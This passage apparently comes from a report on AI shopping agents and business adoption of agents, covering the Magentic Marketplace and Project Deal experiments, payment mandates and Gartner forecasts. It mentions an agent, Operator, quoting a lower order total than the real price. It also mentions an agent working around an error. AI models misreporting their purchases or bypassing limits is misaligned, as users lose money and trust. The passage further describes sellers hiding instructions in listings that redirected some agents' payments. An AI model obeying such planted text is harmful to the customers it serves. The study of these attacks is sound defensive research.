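An agent that shops for a person has a narrower job, but it has to compare offers from sellers who want that person's money. To study this, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (*Magentic Marketplace*, 2025) built a simulated market in which agents representing customers dealt with agents representing restaurants and building contractors. Most of the researchers work at Microsoft.

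Each customer wanted one to three items and one or two features, such as outdoor seating. An order that met every requirement was worth twice the average price of the items, and any other order was worth nothing. If the items cost $20 on average, an agent that bought them for $18 from a suitable restaurant would gain its customer $22, while an agent that paid $15 at a restaurant without the required seating would lose the customer $15.

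Given the three businesses that best matched each request, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible result. When the agents had to search for themselves, the leading models still did better than simply buying from the cheapest business that sold the right items, because they asked the businesses about features such as parking.

As the number of search results rose from three to 100, customers' gains fell by 4.3 percent with GPT-4o, 44 percent with GPT-5 and 65.4 percent with Claude Sonnet 4, though the researchers ran GPT-5 with minimal reasoning. Most models contacted only a few businesses however many they were shown, so people who expect an agent to search the whole market may be disappointed.

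The agents also strongly favoured the first offer they received. They accepted it 60 to 100 percent of the time, depending on the model and the type of business, and hardly ever accepted the third. Bansal and colleagues put the advantage of responding first at 10 to 30 times, though it was only 4.5 times for GPT-4.1 hiring contractors. If agents rarely wait for a better offer, a business can win customers by replying faster instead of charging less, though taking the first offer does no harm if the sellers are equally good.

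The researchers then let some businesses cheat. Some claimed fake awards or invented reviews, others warned of food poisoning at rival restaurants, and others hid instructions to the customer's agent in their descriptions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted nearly all of these tactics, but GPT-4o and two small open models often didn't. Hidden instructions could redirect all of those three models' payments to the dishonest business.

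Sonnet 4.5 was also one of two models that in some cases always accepted the first offer, so an agent that isn't fooled by a fake award can still be a poor shopper. Its resistance to manipulation may also weaken in a longer conversation. Claudius ran on Sonnet 4.5 for part of the second phase of Project Vend, and Anthropic employees still managed to manipulate it. They could keep talking and try something else, whereas the cheating businesses in the simulation relied on fixed descriptions.

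The test used 2025 models in a market of invented businesses, where nobody left reviews or asked for refunds. Real sellers who cheat risk losing future customers, but they also have more time to learn which tricks work.

### A bad deal can go unnoticed

In December 2025, Anthropic tried a market with real goods, which *Project Deal* (2026) describes. Sixty-nine employees each told an agent in a short interview what they wanted to buy and sell. Each agent had $100 to spend and negotiated with the others without asking its owner to approve anything. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, and the employees then exchanged the goods in person.

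The participants were broadly satisfied, and 46 percent said they would pay for a similar service. One agent bought its user a snowboard identical to one he already had. It had guessed his taste correctly but had no information about what he owned, which can easily go unmentioned in a ten-minute interview.

Anthropic also ran versions of the market in which it gave some people a weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5, without telling them. On average across all the versions, agents using the stronger Claude Opus 4.5 paid $2.45 less for the same item and sold it for $2.68 more. In one case, Opus sold a broken folding bike for $65, and Haiku sold it to the same buyer for $38. Yet people rated the deals as equally fair whichever model had made them. Of 28 people who had each model once in the mixed markets, 11 preferred the results they got with Haiku.

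A saving of $2.45 is about 12 percent of the average price in the experiment. Few people would complain about overpaying by that much, because they usually wouldn't know what a better agent would have paid. Fowler noticed his eggs because he hadn't ordered any. Alerts and refunds help with mistakes like that, but not when an agent regularly pays slightly too much. The effect would probably be smaller in ordinary shops, where agents can't haggle over most prices.

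Telling an agent to bargain hard made no clear difference to the prices. The participants were volunteers trading with colleagues, which is much safer than dealing with strangers. Anthropic said it doesn't think people should deploy agents this way in the real world.

### Which limits would have stopped the eggs?

Payment companies can limit an agent without relying on its judgement. Google's payment protocol for agents, AP2, uses cryptographically signed "mandates", according to Bansal and colleagues. Google developed AP2 with more than 60 organisations, including Mastercard and PayPal.

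A cryptographic signature lets others check who approved a text and whether anyone has changed it since. If Fowler had signed a mandate for a dozen eggs at no more than $10 including delivery, a payment system that enforced it would have rejected the Instacart order. The mandate would also have settled what he had authorised. But a signature can't show that the agent chose well, and a broad mandate such as "groceries up to $50" would have allowed the purchase.

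Other limits would have had different effects on the same order.

| Limit | Effect on the $31.43 order | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Signed mandate for eggs up to $10 | Blocks it | The agent pays $9 when another shop charges $6 |
| Spending cap of $50 | Allows it | The agent wastes anything up to $50 |
| Card number that works only once | Allows it | The one purchase is wrong or too expensive |
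| Confirmation that the payment system enforces | Holds it until the user approves | The user approves without reading |
| No access to payment | Blocks it | The user buys the wrong thing on the agent's advice |

A cap and a single-use card number work well together. The cap limits the size of a purchase, and the single-use number prevents the agent, or anyone who steals the number, from making another. The agent can still make one purchase within the cap that the user didn't want.

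A final confirmation lets the user check that they want the purchase, provided it shows the right information. If Operator had asked for approval and quoted its own total of $19.68, Fowler might have agreed without knowing that the real price was $11.75 higher. The amount shown should therefore come from the shop or the payment system. The agent also shouldn't be able to approve its own purchases, as Crane proposed for deletions, so the request could go to the user's banking app.

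OpenAI also lets users interrupt ChatGPT agent and take control of its browser at any time, according to AARP, an American organisation for older people. That wouldn't have helped Fowler, who was away from his computer.

### Who pays when the user objects?

The rules for disputed purchases are unsettled. In April 2026, Anthropic wrote that legal and policy frameworks for AI models that transact on people's behalf "simply don't exist yet". It also expected more trade between agents soon, which suggests it considered such trade uncommon at the time.

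Deciding these disputes fairly would require a record of what the user asked for, what the agent ordered and what the user approved. In the egg case, OpenAI's product held the user's request for research, while Instacart had only the order. Without a signed mandate or something similar, a shop would have to take the customer's word for what they had told their agent.

Agents may also handle some of the complaints, which could make refunds quicker. But when the Princeton researchers tested customer-service agents on τ-bench, wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation. A shopper could then need a person to correct mistakes by both the shopping agent and the customer-service agent.

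### When is it worth letting an agent buy?

Even so, people needn't keep agents away from their money altogether. Fowler also asked Operator to look for a cheaper internet plan from his provider, Comcast. It first misread a $13 saving as a price of $13 a month. When he asked for the full cost, it gave the right total and found in the fine print that the price would rise by $16 after an introductory period. Many people would have missed that, and an agent that reads the terms every time could save its user money.

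For small purchases, the time saved can be worth more than occasional mistakes cost. Suppose an agent saves its user 15 minutes on a grocery order, and the user values an hour at $20. Each order then saves $5 worth of time. If the card has a $50 limit and one order in 20 is useless, mistakes cost at most $2.50 per order on average, so the user comes out ahead even without refunds.

If an agent books a nonrefundable $600 flight and gets the date wrong one time in 20, its mistakes cost $30 per booking on average, which is more than the $20 value of the hour it saves the user. With free cancellation, a wrong booking might take only 20 minutes of the user's time to fix, which averages about 33 cents per booking. Delegating would then make sense at the same error rate, as long as the user notices the wrong date before the cancellation period ends.

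## Will most agent projects fail, and what is agent washing?

An agent is worth having if it saves a company more than it costs in fees and mistakes. On June 25, 2025, the research and advisory company Gartner (2025) predicted that companies would cancel over 40 percent of agentic AI projects, meaning those built around agents, by the end of 2027. It expected the cancellations to result from escalating costs, unclear business value or inadequate risk controls.

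Retellings often change the forecast slightly. Sbeglia Nin's *Gartner* uses "will fail" in its headline, although a company can cancel a project that works. The opening of Reuters' *Over 40% of agentic AI projects will be scrapped by 2027* (2025) mentions cost and unclear value but leaves out risk controls, the reason that matters most for permissions.

Gartner also published a January 2025 poll of 3,412 webinar attendees about their organisations' investment in agentic AI. Nineteen percent reported significant investment, 42 percent conservative investment and 8 percent none, while 31 percent were waiting or unsure. The poll didn't measure cancellations, so the 40 percent can't have come from it. AlgeriaTech (2026) nevertheless presented Gartner's prediction as a finding from a poll of more than 3,400 organisations that had invested in agents.

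Sceptics usually omit the optimistic forecasts in the same announcement. Gartner expected agents to make at least 15 percent of day-to-day work decisions on their own by 2028, up from zero in 2024. It also expected 33 percent of business applications to include agentic AI by then, up from less than 1 percent. Two months later, Gartner (2025) predicted that 40 percent of business applications would have agents for specific tasks by the end of 2026. These forecasts are compatible with the gloomy one, because a company could cancel four of its ten agent projects and let the other six make a large share of its routine decisions.

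### How good is the forecast as evidence?

Gartner's announcement doesn't explain how it arrived at 40 percent, or what counts as a project or a cancellation. If a company ends a three-month trial on schedule and buys a different product, one analyst might call that a cancellation and another a useful experiment. Gartner also sells advice about technology, so it benefits when executives are excited about agents and worried about getting them wrong. The forecast may still be right, but nobody can check it until the end of 2027, and the result may depend on who counts the cancellations.

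Gartner has a decent record on a similar question, at least by its own count. In July 2024, Gartner (2024) predicted that companies would abandon at least 30 percent of generative AI projects after a proof of concept, or small trial, by the end of 2025. It gave nearly the same reasons, plus poor data quality. Gartner's *Why 50% of GenAI Projects Fail* later put the actual figure at 50 percent or more. CIO Dive (2025) reported a similar result from a survey by S&P Global Market Intelligence, in which the average organisation had scrapped 46 percent of its AI trials before they reached production.

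Compared with those figures, cancelling 40 percent of agent projects would be unremarkable. Anushree Verma, the analyst Gartner quoted, described most agent projects as early experiments or trials. Companies run cheap trials partly to find out which ideas to drop, so a company that never cancelled one might be too cautious in what it tries or too slow to give up.

Verma also criticised the technology. She said the models of mid-2025 couldn't achieve complex business goals by themselves or follow nuanced instructions over time, which is close to what Marcus was saying that year.

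### What is agent washing?

In the same announcement, Gartner also popularised the claim that many vendors engage in "agent washing", which means selling chatbots, assistants or scripted automation as AI agents. Gartner estimated that only about 130 of the thousands of vendors offering agentic AI were "real".

For example, three vendors each sell a shop a product called a refund agent. A customer writes to the shop, "Two of my four mugs arrived broken, and I've moved house since I ordered."

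| Product | What it does with the message | Who chooses the steps |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | Explains the refund policy and links to a form | The customer, who has to do the rest |
| Scripted workflow | Finds the order, confirms that it cost under $50 and refunds all four mugs | The programmer, in advance |
| Agent | Finds the order, asks for a photo, refunds two mugs and offers to send replacements to the new address | The model, after each result |

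The scripted workflow may also use a language model to read the message, so it is easy to mistake for an agent. To tell the two apart, a buyer can send the product several odd requests and read the log of what it did. The product is probably a workflow if it always takes one of a few routes or passes everything unusual to staff, and probably an agent if a surprising result leads it to try something different. Simple requests don't help much, since an agent may handle them in the same steps as a script.

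A buyer should also ask what the product is allowed to do without a person's approval. In May 2026, Gartner (2026) divided agents into four levels. At the first level, agents only read data. At the second, they draft or recommend, and people carry out the actions. At the third, they act after a person approves each action, and at the fourth, they act alone within set limits. These levels don't show whether a product is an agent, because a script can issue refunds overnight without approval and a real agent may have read-only access.

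A workflow is often a better purchase than an agent. Verma said that many uses sold as agentic don't need an agent, and a fixed rule for small refunds is cheaper to run and easier to check.

### Why does the label matter for permissions?

A buyer who believes a product is an agent may give it broad access so that it can handle whatever comes up. The scripted refund product only needs to read orders and issue refunds under $50. If the shop gives it an administrator's token instead, anyone who steals the token gets permissions that the script never needed.

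Labelling an agent as "automation" is more dangerous than agent washing. Suppose a vendor replaces its script with an agent but doesn't change the product's "automation" label. The shop may leave the old token in place. That token was safe with a script that could only issue refunds, but it may not be safe with a model that looks for ways around an error, as the PocketOS agent did.

Agent washing also distorts what buyers learn about agents. A shop that tries a rebranded chatbot may conclude that agents are useless, while one that buys a well-written script sold as an agent may conclude that agents are reliable enough to work unsupervised. In a Gartner (2025) survey of marketing technology leaders, 45 percent of those piloting or using agents said that vendors' products fell short of the promised business performance. Some of them may have bought something that wasn't an agent, but half of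 the leaders also said their own organisations lacked the technology and data that agents need.

The estimate of 130 vendors deserves less confidence than the idea of agent washing. In its announcement, Gartner didn't name the vendors or give the test they passed. The estimate also doesn't measure how often a buyer gets a real agent, because a few large vendors may make most of the sales. It dates from June 2025, four months after the first preview of Claude Code. A small company can now build a real agent, though perhaps not a good one, by connecting a leading model to a few tools, so the number is probably much higher today.

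### Did 95 percent of AI pilots bring no return?

People often cite Gartner's forecast with a more dramatic number from MIT NANDA's *The GenAI Divide* (2025), a July report from a project at the MIT Media Lab. Its summary states that companies had invested $30 billion to $40 billion in generative AI and that 95 percent of organisations were getting "zero return". The headline of Estrada's article on the report, *MIT report* (2025), stated that 95 percent of companies' generative AI pilots "are failing".

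The headline gives a share of pilots, while the summary gives a share of organisations. If ten companies each ran ten pilots and each had one successful pilot, 90 percent of the pilots would have failed, but every company would have had a return. The report uses both units. Virtualization Review's *MIT Report Finds Most AI Business Investments Fail, Reveals 'GenAI Divide'* (2025) quotes a passage in which 5 percent of integrated pilots are "extracting millions in value" and the vast majority have no measurable effect on profit and loss. It is unclear which group would include a pilot that saved $200,000.

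An AI project may also have a return that nobody measured. Gartner (2026) surveyed 1,303 people at organisations with revenue of at least $50 million and found that companies with weak tracking didn't know the return on 29 percent of their AI initiatives.

The sample is also small for such a precise figure. According to AI News, the researchers analysed more than 300 publicly known deployments, held 52 interview sessions and surveyed 153 senior leaders. Five percent would be about three organisations if it came from the interviews, or about eight leaders if it came from the survey. Even in a random sample, three successes out of 52 would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 1 to 16 percent. Companies also choose which deployments to make public, so those 300 may not be typical. Another article, titled *MIT report*, gives different numbers, 150 interviews and 350 employees, so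 the report itself is a better starting point for judging the sample.

The 95 percent figure covers only official investments. Fortune (2025) reported that the same study found employees at more than 90 percent of companies using personal chatbot accounts for work, while only 40 percent of companies had official subscriptions. If an employee uses a personal account to finish a report an hour early, the company benefits, but that benefit won't appear in any pilot's results.

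More importantly, the claim is about generative AI in general, including chatbots that can't take actions, so it can't show how agents performed. It may still be a fair warning about business plans.

### Are companies giving up on agents?

In a more recent McKinsey survey by Tinkoff and colleagues, which covered 1,719 people in 97 countries, the share of large organisations scaling agents rose from 27 to 40 percent. The share of smaller ones stayed at 22 percent.

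Companies are using more agents, but the share reporting that AI adds to their profits hasn't grown. In the 2026 survey, 37 percent of respondents said that AI had contributed at least something to their organisation's operating profit. McKinsey considers this about the same as in 2025, when the figure was 39 percent according to IT Brief Australia. The 37 percent covers every kind of AI and organisations of every size, so the survey doesn't show how much agents contributed at the large companies that were scaling them.

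Agent washing could inflate the adoption figures too. McKinsey told its respondents that agents are systems that can plan and carry out several steps autonomously, but a manager whose company bought a rebranded chatbot might still have counted it as an agent.

The consulting firm KPMG found much more enthusiasm in the spring of 2026. In its survey of 2,145 senior leaders, *Global AI Pulse Q2 2026* (2026), 76 percent agreed that AI was delivering meaningful business value, but only 7 percent placed their organisation in the most advanced phase, "established ROI" (return on investment). The surveys look less contradictory when ordered by how demanding their measures of AI's success are.

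| Measure of success | Share |
|---|---|
| Integrated pilots that produced millions in value (MIT NANDA) | 5% |
| AI contributes at least 5% of operating profit and "significant" value (Tinkoff and colleagues) | 6% |
| Organisation has reached "established ROI" (KPMG) | 7% |
| AI contributes anything to operating profit (Tinkoff and colleagues) | 37% |
| AI delivers "meaningful business value" (KPMG) | 76% |
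| AI has improved the respondent's own productivity (Tinkoff and colleagues) | 80% |

The first three figures measure different things, so their closeness is partly coincidence. Someone could accurately quote the top of the table to call AI a failure, or the bottom to sell it.

### How many projects have companies actually cancelled?

Nobody seems to have published a reliable cancellation rate for agent projects. KPMG came fairly close by asking whether companies had questioned, delayed or scaled back agents because the costs had begun to outweigh the value. About a quarter had scaled back and another quarter had delayed or paused, for a total of 49 percent. The question had no option for cancelling a project, and a company that postponed one agent while expanding five others could have answered yes.

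Sinch, which sells communications software, found a higher figure. It surveyed 2,527 senior decision-makers, and 74 percent of the enterprises had withdrawn or shut down a live agent that communicated with customers (Carey, 2026, *New Sinch Data Reveals 74% of Enterprises Have Rolled Back AI Agents*). The rate was 81 percent among organisations with mature rules for managing AI, according to CX Dive. Those organisations may notice more problems because they monitor their agents better, or they may run more agents.

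Gartner's *What the 2026 Hype Cycle for Agentic AI Reveals* reports that only 17 percent of organisations had deployed AI agents at all, which is hard to reconcile with the finding that three-quarters of companies had withdrawn them. Sinch surveyed large enterprises, which explains some of the gap, and its respondents may also have counted chatbots that Gartner's wouldn't.

Even a single firm's figures can vary widely from quarter to quarter. KPMG reported that the share of American companies deploying agents rose from 11 percent in the first quarter of 2025 to 42 percent in the third, then fell to 26 percent in the fourth. Taken literally, the drop would mean that more than a third of the companies with agents gave them up within about three months. KPMG said the decline didn't match what it saw at leading companies. It seems at least as likely that the drop came from a change in who answered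 or in what they understood by "agent".

### Would cancelled projects show that permissions are dangerous?

A company may cancel an agent that never makes a mistake because the agent costs more than having staff do the work. Suppose staff cost $3 per customer request, while an agent costs $1 per request plus $2,500 a month to maintain. At 1,000 requests a month, the agent costs $3,500 and the staff $3,000, so the company should cancel the agent. At 2,000 requests, the same agent costs $4,500 and the staff $6,000, so the company should keep it.

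However, unreliability can also raise costs. If the company with 2,000 requests has to pay a clerk $1 to check each answer, the total rises to $6,500 and the agent loses money. The company would give cost as its reason for dropping the agent, although it could have kept one that didn't need checking. Bain, another consulting firm, describes this problem in a 2026 survey of 951 respondents. Some companies approved agents assuming they would fully automate the work, but ended up with a system that sends many decisions to people.

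Only 7 percent of companies in Bain's survey had fully autonomous agents in production, so most cancellations would reveal little about unsupervised agents. The most common arrangement, used by 38 percent, was to require human approval, and another 32 percent had a person step in when the agent met something it couldn't handle confidently. Around the time of its forecast, in May and June 2025, Gartner (2025) surveyed 360 managers of business applications and found that only 15 percent were considering, piloting or deploying agents that need no human oversight.

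Failures in IT operations are more relevant because agents there may change live systems. Gartner (2026) surveyed 782 leaders in this field and found that 28 percent of AI uses fully succeeded and 20 percent failed outright. The leaders saw failures most often in software that repairs systems automatically and in agents that manage work within and between systems. Gartner attributed these failures to leaders expecting more than the tools could reliably deliver in complex, unpredictable conditions. This supports the critics on reliability, but a use can fail by missing its financial target without damaging anything. Thirty-eight percent of the leaders also blamed poor or missing data.

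The reasons for withdrawing an agent can be better evidence about permissions than the number withdrawn. In Sinch's survey, nearly a third of organisations named exposure of customer data as the leading cause, ahead of hallucination or harm to the brand at 22 percent. Another 16 percent couldn't work out what had gone wrong. An agent can expose customer data only if it has access to them, so such exposure is the kind of harm that critics such as Whittaker warn about.

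Gartner's May 2026 forecast is also closer to the critics' concern than the famous one. Gartner predicts that by 2027, 40 percent of enterprises will demote or decommission autonomous agents because of governance gaps they discover only after incidents in production. The two forecasts are easy to confuse because both use 40 percent, but the newer one counts companies, not projects. A company with 100 agents would count if it demoted one. Demotion can also mean requiring approval for each action, which many critics want. Like the earlier forecast, this one has no published method.

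A project's survival is equally poor evidence that its permissions are safe. If an agent saves a company money for eleven months and deletes the customer database in the twelfth, a survey in the tenth month will count it as a success. Cancelling projects may not reduce the total risk either. In April 2026, Gartner (2026) predicted that the average Fortune 500 company would have more than 150,000 agents in use by 2028, up from fewer than 15 in 2025, and reported that only 13 percent of organisations thought they had the right governance for AI agents. If that forecast is roughly right, companies could cancel 40 percent of their agent projects and still have thousands of times as many agents as in 2025.
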